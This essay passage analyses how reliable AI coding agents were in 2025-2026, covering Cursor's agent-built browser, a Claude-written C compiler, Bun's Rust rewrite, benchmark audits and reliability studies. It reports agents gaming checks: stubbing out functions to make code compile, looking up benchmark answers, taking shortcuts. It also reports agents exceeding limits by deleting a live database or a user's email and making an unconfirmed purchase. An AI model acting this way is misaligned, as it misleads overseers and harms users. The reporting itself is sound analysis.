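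Anthropic listed a context window of a million tokens for most of its current models, five times that of Opus 4.5 and half of the first tenfold increase that Lambert thought possible by the end of 2026. Compaction worked the same way but happened later. A user who had been losing instructions every few hours might now lose them once a day, which is an improvement for work that fits in a day.

The notes had also become easier to maintain. Claude Code could now check a user's instruction files for conflicts, outdated advice and references to files that no longer existed, then propose edits for the user to approve. It was closer than in October 2025 to remembering a correction for a month without a person maintaining its notes. Auto memory could do this for a simple preference in a single project, but not reliably, and Anthropic still advised users to review their files from time to time.

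Amodei forecast that continual learning would take a year or two, which means early 2028 at the latest, so his forecast hasn't failed. But of the faults Karpathy listed, the lack of continual learning was the one the winter's releases had reduced least, and a year later it still looked like the strongest reason to expect working agents to take a long time.

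## What long unattended coding runs produced

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it reported that the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. An agent that can work overnight unattended seems very similar to the employee Karpathy had in mind.

OpenAI didn't name the tasks in these runs or say how many runs lasted that long, how many succeeded, or what they cost. It wrote that the model would keep revising its code and "ultimately deliver a successful result", but its only example was a trimmed and sped-up video of the model reorganizing Codex's code. The same model failed every attempt at METR's two 20-hour projects.

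A 24-hour run is also weak evidence that the task was hard. Unlike METR's time horizons, running time depends on the speed of the model, the length of the project's tests and how often the agent repeats itself. An agent stuck on one failing test for a day runs longer than one that does a day's human work in an hour. The agents' output is more useful evidence, and outsiders can inspect it for two projects from early 2026 because the code is public.

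### A web browser in a week

On 14 January 2026, Cursor, a startup that makes an AI code editor, announced that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser, writing over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, posted that the browser "kind of works", and the post drew over 6 million views, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*.

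Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, was mainly studying how to make many agents cooperate. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes his first design, in which all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three. Lin then replaced the locks with a simpler check, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes for long periods without making progress.

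His third design divided the agents into planners, workers and a judge. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task, finished it and submitted the change without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle the judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak. He found GPT-5.2 much better than Claude Opus 4.5 for this work, because Opus tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

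Two days after the announcement, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser from the published code and got 34 errors. The programmer also checked 100 earlier commits and found none that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Cursor had merged recent changes while the project's automatic checks were failing, and it hadn't said which version, if any, was known to work. The programmer conceded that Cursor had never explicitly claimed that the browser worked.

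Lin said he let the agents introduce small errors because they would spend too much time waiting for one another if every commit had to compile. Errors appeared at a steady rate, and other agents fixed them within a few commits. This is compatible with what embedding-shapes found. The project had nearly 30,000 commits, or about 180 an hour if the agents made them all in one week, so 100 commits may cover little more than half an hour. If new errors arrive as fast as agents fix the old ones, the code may almost never compile. That is reasonable in an experiment, but somebody has to fix the remaining errors before anyone can use the program. embedding-shapes also suspected that the browser had never built at all, but this is probably wrong, since Lin's agents had been comparing screenshots of its output with reference images.

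By 19 January the project had build instructions. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working browser window, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note on Lin's post of the same name. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus icon near one of them. In a demonstration a few days later, Wikipedia and CNN were usable but slow. JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, was off because an agent had disabled the unfinished part of the browser that runs it.

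It isn't clear who repaired the build between 16 and 19 January, so the browser Willison tried may differ from the one the agents produced. According to the headline on Goldman's article, the agents worked "with no human help". Lin wrote more cautiously in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the agents made "the vast majority" of the commits and that the result was "almost entirely runnable".

The agents also included existing code in a browser that Cursor had described as built from scratch. They used Taffy, a library that does part of the page layout, and one agent added a ready-made JavaScript engine rather than wait for the agents that were writing one. Lin said he had never specified which parts they should write themselves. He may well be right that this was a gap in his instructions, but a new employee would probably have asked. Nobody could correct the agents during a run because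 Lin's harness only allowed him to stop it.

embedding-shapes then tried the job a different way, directing a single Codex agent for three days. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the result was 20,000 lines of Rust that displayed his blog with everything in the right place except one missing image. Cursor's project had by then reached about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. Nobody has compared the two browsers systematically, and Cursor's was attempting more of the web. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the million lines were not a measure of progress, and that a person who keeps steering can replace an enormous amount of unattended work.

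This browser would not have been acceptable as an employee's finished work. Jonas Nelle, one of Cursor's engineers, told Goldman that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it, and Lin never meant it for real use. The experiment does count against the idea that agents soon lose track of a large project, because these agents kept adding working features for days. But Lin wrote that the agents still needed fresh starts to combat "drift and tunnel vision".

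### A C compiler for $20,000

Three weeks later Anthropic published a project with clearer results. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, assigned 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, which translates C source code into instructions that a processor can run. It had to be able to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Carlini was testing his employer's newest model, but he was frank about where it failed.

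His harness was simple. A script started Claude Code with a fixed set of instructions and restarted it whenever a session ended. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file named after the task into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that tracks changes to the code, forced the second to choose something else. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes, submitted its own and deleted its task file. There was no planner, and each agent usually picked the next most obvious problem.

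Carlini made locks work where Cursor had given up on them. This was probably because he had fewer agents and gave each task its own lock, so an agent that failed to release its lock held up only that task.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and no single agent worked the whole time. Sixteen agents running around the clock for two weeks would work about 5,400 hours in total, so the average session lasted under three hours. Carlini had the agents keep progress files for later sessions, which made up for the lack of continual learning for this job, but every agent had to spend a good deal of time working out where things stood.

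Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests. He gathered high-quality test suites for compilers and wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs. The agents would solve whatever problem the tests posed, so an error in the tests would lead them to solve the wrong one. To save space in the model's context window, the tests printed only a few lines and wrote the details to a file. Because Claude can't tell the time and would "happily spend hours running tests", he added a fast option that ran a 1% or 10% sample. Each agent got the same sample on every run, so it could tell whether it had broken something, and the samples varied between agents so that together they covered the full set.

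While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, the standard free C compiler, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the agent handed some of those files back to GCC and retried until it had narrowed down the fault. This let the agents fix different files at the same time.

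The finished compiler had 100,000 lines and cost just under $20,000. It could compile a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor, the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, the video software FFmpeg, and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access, although the public code used to train the model probably included several open-source C compilers.

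Claude's compiler also had serious gaps. On PCs, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start, which can be at most 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes, so the agents had it call GCC for that step, which Carlini described as cheating. His demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because Claude's were still buggy. Programs built with Claude's compiler ran less efficiently than those GCC built with all optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly couldn't, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

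Carlini had set the same project for earlier Claude models, which makes it a rough measure of progress. Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that passed large test suites, but its compiler couldn't build any large real program. Opus 4.6 wrote one that could. That improvement fits the February jump in METR's figures better than the jump programmers reported in December.

Judged as an employee's work, the compiler is much more convincing than the browser. Carlini estimated that it cost a fraction of what writing it himself would have, and it did most of what he asked. But a good contractor would have finished the difficult last part, or said early on that it wasn't possible. Writing a C compiler is also a well-documented exercise that many people have completed, whereas Karpathy's complaint in October was about code that nobody had written before.

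### What the agents could check their work against

In both projects, the agents could check their own work. Cursor put the web standards inside the project, and Lin told Willison that comments in the agents' code often refer to them. The agents could also compare a page with a reference image, and Rust's strict compiler rejected many mistakes before the program ran. Carlini's agents could check their work against test suites and GCC. Willison had predicted a few weeks earlier that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he called the existing conformance suites (public tests of whether a browser follows the standards) the "cheat code".

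These checks help explain why the compounding of errors that Marcus described did not ruin either run. They also limit how far the results apply to other work, because very few office tasks come with a finished, correct version to compare against. Even in the compiler project, 16 agents were no better than one at the Linux kernel until Carlini found a way to use GCC.

People still chose the goal, decided how to divide the work and built the system for evaluating it. Carlini watched for Claude's mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them, including stricter automatic checks near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones. Lin said that the wording of his instructions mattered more than the harness or the model. In both cases, a skilled engineer spent weeks managing the agents.

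Companies soon began selling runs of this length to ordinary customers. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026), published on 12 February, lists a new chat platform that an agent built in 36 hours and a mobile app built in 30. One customer described a 52-hour task that produced 151,000 lines of code for a project he had expected to take three months. Cursor chose these examples itself. It also claimed that customers accepted the long-running agents' changes about as often as other agents' changes. Its agents propose a plan and wait for a person to approve it, because a slightly wrong assumption at the start can produce a completely wrong result a day later. Cursor wrote that the best models, left to themselves, often "forget the big picture" or stop when a task is partly done.

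### How long people let Claude Code run

Very few people were leaving agents to run unattended for long. The best figures from that winter are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which measured the length of turns in Claude Code. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January.

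The growth stayed smooth when new models came out, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic gave two possible reasons: the number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people had gone back to work from their holiday projects. The second reason fits Fowler's account of December, when people finally had time to give agents larger jobs.

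Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more independence than users gave them. Part of its evidence was that a very long turn lasted about 42 minutes, while METR estimated that Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warned that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Speed may explain most of the difference, because if Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it needs about 43 minutes for a five-hour job. The median turn of 45 seconds is better evidence, because it is short at any plausible speed.

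Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have stopped checking every action and started watching for trouble. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

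Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Karpathy complained in January that models don't ask when they are confused. These figures are some evidence against that, but Anthropic admitted that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and Claude itself sorted the stops into categories.

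These figures on turns and interruptions come only from interactive sessions of Claude Code, so they probably leave out runs like Carlini's, where a script starts each session. In the sessions they cover, most people gave Claude Code work in 45-second pieces, much shorter than the tasks they would give an employee. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, again as judged by Claude.

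### Rewriting Bun in Rust

By the summer of 2026, a project on the scale of Cursor's browser had gone into a product that people used every day. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,000 lines in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and acquired Bun the previous December.

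Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, so that it couldn't persuade them. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once.

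Within two minutes of starting on the full set, agents were undoing one another's work with Git commands. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins. He dealt with such problems by changing the instructions for all the agents, and rarely corrected the code himself. The agents ran day and night, but this was not an unattended run in Cursor's sense, because Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work and reading the output.

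Bun's test suite had over a million checks and was written in TypeScript, so it worked the same for the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May, after it had passed the whole suite on every platform with no tests skipped or deleted. At Anthropic's list prices, the work would have cost about $165,000, or 16 cents for each of the million lines it added, close to the 20 cents per line for Carlini's compiler. Sumner thought the job would have taken three engineers about a year. That estimate may be too low, because rewrites tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that a rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years.

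Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, an agent left a temporary number in the code with a comment that a later phase would replace it, but none did. The number limited Bun to about 270,000 long file names, down from 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Two reviewing agents and a million checks missed the error. A careless junior programmer could make the same mistake, although a senior colleague reviewing the change would have had a good chance of noticing the comment.

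Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". In July Willison searched the Claude Code program on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which confirms that Anthropic had shipped the rewrite. When Sumner published his account, the general release of the Rust version was still in testing.

Carlini had said that his compiler could not yet replace a real one. In Sumner's account, published five months later, agents produced code good enough to replace the original. The newer model was surely part of the reason, but the tasks also differed. Carlini's agents wrote a new program, while Sumner's translated an existing one nearly line by line, using the original as a specification. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the Swift language, had expected AI to take over this kind of work first. In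 his review of Carlini's compiler, which Willison (2026) summarizes in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner thought that rewriting and translation were becoming tasks for AI while design and stewardship grew more important. Anthropic later reported that individual developers at the company had migrated ten code packages within a month, some hundreds of thousands of lines long.

Of all these runs, the Bun port comes closest to the employee standard. Companies pay teams of engineers for this kind of work, and Bun's developers accepted the result and built on it without redoing it. But Sumner was unusually well qualified to supervise it. He had written the original Zig code, so he could check a Rust file against the Zig file it was translated from. The port also did not replace the three engineers in his estimate. He wrote that the team would never have spent a year on a rewrite, and that the realistic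 alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bugs forever.

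## How reliable the agents were

Sumner's port of Bun passed more than a million checks and still introduced 19 faults. Those faults were tolerable because skilled people were there to find and fix them. An agent working without such people would have to be right far more often. Karpathy told Patel that working on this kind of improvement at Tesla had reinforced his expectation that working agents would take a long time.

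### The march of nines

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In about 2014, he had taken a ride around Palo Alto with Waymo, Google's self-driving car project. He remembered the ride as perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. More than a decade later, he said self-driving was still nowhere near done. He explained the delay with a rule he called the march of nines, which holds that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. In about five years at Tesla, he said, his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines".

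The number of nines in a success rate p is

nines = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Each extra nine of reliability means a tenth as many failures. A success rate of 90% is one nine and 99% is two, while 50% is 0.3 nines and 80% is 0.7. Going from 80% to 90% is therefore as big an improvement on this scale as going from 99% to 99.5%, because both halve the failures.

Tesla's pace works out to 20 to 30 months for each added nine of reliability. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is about 0.7 nines. Ten years at Tesla's pace would add four to six more. Even at the low end, an agent would fail only one task in 50,000, which is more reliable than most employers expect an intern to be. If 99% is good enough for supervised work, agents starting from 80% would reach it in two to three years. On its own, the march of nines supports a ten-year estimate only if agents need about five nines, or if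 nines come more slowly in software than in cars.

METR's time horizons imply a similar rate of improvement. In Ord's simple model, once failures are fairly rare, doubling an agent's horizon halves its failure rate on tasks of a given length. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting failures tenfold, which takes about 3.3 doublings. At METR's original pace of a doubling every seven months, that is just under two years per nine, which is within Tesla's range. At the faster pace since 2023, it is about 14 months. Karpathy's rule and METR's curve both describe failures shrinking by a constant factor, although the rule sounds like an argument for patience and people usually cite the curve for short timelines. The bigger disagreement is over how many nines an agent needs.

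The match depends on Ord's model, which did not fit Opus 4.5 well. Karpathy's rule is also about work rather than time, so an industry that spends far more than Tesla did may add nines of reliability faster.

### Whether software needs as many nines as driving

Patel objected that self-driving took so long because mistakes on the road can do so much harm. Karpathy thought the same was true of some software. He made an exception for a lot of vibe coding, where people let a model write code without reading it closely. But he called the possible harm from mistakes in production code "almost unbounded", because one can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people.

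Patel strengthened Karpathy's point by comparing agents with human drivers, who he said make one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years. An agent writes code constantly, so it would produce seven years' worth of output much sooner. Even at a human error rate, it would make serious mistakes more often than a person.

However, companies can test code before releasing it and roll it back if it fails, whereas they can't undo a car crash. That argument holds for most bugs. For example, Bun's developers could raise the file-name limit that an agent had left too low. But rolling back code doesn't retrieve leaked data. How reliable an agent must be therefore depends less on whether the job involves software than on whether someone would notice a mistake in time and could undo it. An agent that drafts changes for review can be far less reliable than one that can delete a customer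 database.

Review adds nines of reliability. If an agent gets 80% of its changes right and a reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones, only 2% of all changes are both wrong and accepted. That raises reliability from 0.7 nines for the agent alone to 1.7 with the reviewer. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer catches subtle errors as often as obvious ones.

Karpathy made a related point to Patel about Waymo, whose cars he thought relied on more remote human help than passengers might expect. In some sense, he said, the driver had only moved out of sight. A coding agent that seems to work may similarly owe part of its success to the people reading its changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that coding assistants became widely used despite imperfect reliability because a person approves the output. They write that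 an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

In *New Paper*, an essay about the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) before reliability stops being an issue. They don't think agents built on language models are on track to get there. Like Karpathy, they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

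Patel had two more objections about how quickly agents would gain nines of reliability. He argued that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models already provide to some extent, so moving an agent into a new occupation might be more like taking a finished car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't persuaded, because he found the models still "pretty fallible". Patel also objected that running another copy of a model costs much less than building another car. Karpathy agreed, saying that bits were "a million times easier" than anything physical.

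The winter's scores give Patel some support. OpenAI's Codex models gained about 0.3 nines on Terminal-Bench 2.0 over twelve weeks, and at that rate a whole nine would take about nine months. But the models had not yet reached the first nine. The scores also come from a benchmark and were reported by OpenAI, which sells the models.

### What maintainers did with code that passed

These calculations count code as a success if it passes its tests. An open-source project's maintainers, the people who look after it, must also accept the code. They review each pull request (a proposed change to the code) and either merge it or ask for revisions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes maintainers' reviews of agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems.

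METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, covering 95 of the 500 problems, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, which shows how much a review depends on the reviewer. METR treated 68% as the best achievable result, so a model that had 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

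Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The share of problems counted as solved was on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did. If an agent passed the tests on 80% of problems and half of those solutions failed review, its success rate would be 40%, or 0.2 nines instead of 0.7.

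Some rejections were about style, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. In more serious cases the patch broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly an improvement in code quality, which Karpathy had repeatedly criticized. METR also applied a lower standard, whether a patch was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human fixes met it, but the agents' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

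The agents were at a disadvantage because each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of passing review. But it also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made review easier to pass. An intern's first draft often comes back with comments too, so a rejected patch doesn't show that an agent falls short of the employee standard. The rejections do show that someone still has to review the agents' work, which test scores don't measure.

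The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was already out when Karpathy spoke, so the results support his October verdict but are weaker evidence about the agents of February. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but it considered this weak evidence of a trend. When it included only models that were state of the art on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is too uncertain to show whether the gap was growing.

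### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also fail code that works. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had created. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the audited problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person.

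The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the audited problems. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a working solution that uses a different one fails. The tests were too wide in another 18.8%. One mathematics task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, so a model can fix the described bug and still fail.

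About 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no agent could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the 80.9% that Opus 4.5 reached in November. This is a reasonable explanation for why SWE-bench Verified scores hardly rose over the winter while programmers were reporting a large improvement. It also means the benchmark can't show whether an agent is 99% reliable, because even a perfect agent would score below 90%.

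Some models solved problems that looked impossible, and OpenAI thinks this is because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the web framework Django had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question other models about the benchmark. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of at least some problems or their original fixes, including, in one case, a comment in the code. Flawed tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, and there is no simple way to correct for both.

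OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where GPT-5.2 was ahead of Opus 4.5. It had narrowly trailed Opus 4.5 on the older benchmark. But the audit reflected as badly on OpenAI's own models as on anyone else's, and readers can check its examples. OpenAI later reviewed another coding benchmark and found similar problems, including overly strict tests that contributors had written to check one particular change.

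The audit's findings are compatible with METR's study because the two measured different things. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR had maintainers judge particular patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where most of the faulty tests are likely to be.

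### The same task five times

A manager can't tell from an average score whether an agent that did a job on Monday will do it again on Tuesday. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, including Narayanan, adapted measures of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their twelve measures cover four properties: whether an agent gets the same result each time (consistency), copes with small changes in conditions (robustness), knows when it is likely to be wrong (predictability) and does limited damage when it fails (safety).

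The first version of the paper, in February 2026, tested 14 models. The final version covers 15, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 from the winter, and runs up to mid-2026. Each model attempted tasks from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench has the agent handle refunds and bookings for an airline's customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

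To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task five times and scored it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. If it approves the same refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, it scores 0.04. They averaged the scores over all the tasks, and also measured whether the agent took similar steps and used a similar amount of computing each time.

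In the February version, this formula mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. This made the range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency in *New Paper* too low. In the corrected scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents range from 55% to 87%. Agents often chose similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

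To test robustness, the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, changed date formats and field names, and had GPT-4o reword the instructions. Most agents handled the broken tools and changed formats well. Rewording caused more trouble for some, especially on GAIA. Few human employees would do a job worse because a colleague said "cancel my subscription" instead of "end my plan".

As a test of predictability, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Recent models had become better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their overall success rate, but they improved much less at telling which answers were wrong. One measure of this is the chance that a success received a higher confidence rating than a failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent in the tracker's table gets 80.0% of tasks right but scores only 0.54.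 If it reliably flagged its doubtful answers, someone could check only those. It gives almost no such warning, so a person has to check everything.

The newer models did clearly better on safety, breaking fewer of the researchers' rules. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation in the airline tasks. The researchers keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

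### Whether the gap closed

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate progress on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. They added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 for the final version, and the gap between accuracy and reliability remained in mid-2026. All four models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, according to Princeton University. The tracker stops before Claude Opus 4.8, so it can't show whether the much stronger models released since then have changed this.

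How far reliability lags accuracy depends partly on the scale. In the tracker's table, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability starts high, with less room to improve, because an agent can be reliably wrong. The least accurate agent fails five tasks in six but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency. The march of nines compares shortfalls instead. By that measure, the most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate, and the best reliability score is about two-fifths as far from 1 as the worst. Reliability still lags, but by less than an ordinary chart of the two scores suggests. The researchers note that a straight line through their February results would reach perfect reliability in three years, a projection they don't believe.

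The study also provides little direct evidence about coding agents, since neither benchmark is mainly about writing software. The researchers ran each benchmark in a single harness and plan to try Claude Code and Codex later. The choice of harness could matter a good deal. CORE-Bench, another of the group's benchmarks, asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Opus 4.5 did so much better on it in Claude Code than in the group's own harness that the team at HAL, Princeton University's leaderboard for agents, declared the benchmark solved.

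While checking their harness, the researchers found three ways an agent could reach GAIA's answers. One was a file in a folder the agent could open. In many cases, agents had looked up the answers on a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark. An accuracy score would count this as a success, although an employee who did it would be in trouble. The researchers closed these routes for the final version.

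### Failures in use

Rabanser and colleagues open their paper with three failures outside the laboratory. Business Insider and Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a company's live database, although its instructions forbade it. OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation. A chatbot run by New York City's government advised businesses to break the law. All three failures happened before October 2025, so they aren't evidence about the winter's models. The chatbot also only answered questions, so it wasn't an agent in the sense used here.

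The best-documented case from the winter came in February, when an agent began deleting Summer Yue's email after losing her instruction to wait. As in the Replit failure, the agent did something the user had explicitly forbidden, and the results were hard to undo. Better models still made this kind of mistake, although one case isn't enough to tell whether it had become rarer.

The Princeton group argues that its tests could have caught all three of its example failures before release. For instance, rewording the ban on deleting the database would have shown whether the agent still obeyed it. That is plausible, but easy to say in hindsight. By Yue's account, her agent failed only after compaction, so repeating a short task five times would not have caught the problem. A test for it would have to run long enough to fill the context window, and the group lists reliability over long tasks as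 a subject for future research.

The tests also don't cover attacks, which Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out. In the test Marcus cited, planted instructions succeeded against the most secure system 1.45% of the time, so it had about 1.8 nines of protection. But an attacker can keep trying, and the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is a little over half. For agents that read email from strangers, the risk of attack seems a better reason to expect a long wait than ordinary mistakes are.

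Press reports of failures, such as deleted databases, can't establish a failure rate because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which the Princeton paper cites, people's most frequently mentioned concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking the output. Developers still had not solved the problem by September 2026, when, according to press reports, OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

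## Claude Code's growth and the effect on developers' output

Customers were paying for agents before the agents became reliable. In early December 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November, six months after its general release. Run-rate revenue is the current month's revenue projected over a year (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic acquires Bun*), so customers paid about $83 million that month. By 12 February 2026 the run rate was over $2.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

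Most of that growth came after the holidays. Anthropic said the figure had more than doubled since the beginning of 2026, so it can't have been much above $1.25 billion on 1 January. Revenue grew by about a quarter at most between November and New Year, then doubled in six weeks. Perhaps programmers tried the new models over the break and their employers started paying in January. Weekly active users doubled in those six weeks, but business subscriptions quadrupled, and enterprise customers came to provide over half of Claude Code's revenue. ITPro's *Anthropic says $30bn funding round will help ‘fuel’ frontier AI research* noted that Anthropic had not disclosed the number of users.

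Outsiders can count some of Claude Code's work because many of its commits carry its name. O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026), in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, estimated on 5 February that it was writing 4% of all public commits on GitHub and expected it to pass 20% by the end of the year. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a share above 5% by early 2026. They think this is an undercount, since developers often commit an agent's work under their own names. However, the figure covers only public projects, and a commit can be as small as a one-line change to a hobby program.

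These figures show that people find Claude Code worth paying for, but the gain needed to justify the price is small. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that put no limit on its engineers' use of AI tools. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code, or about $10,300 a year. If an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year, the tool pays for itself once it makes the engineer about 5% more productive. Some of the use also isn't voluntary. The paper notes that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of its staff and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

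### METR's two trials

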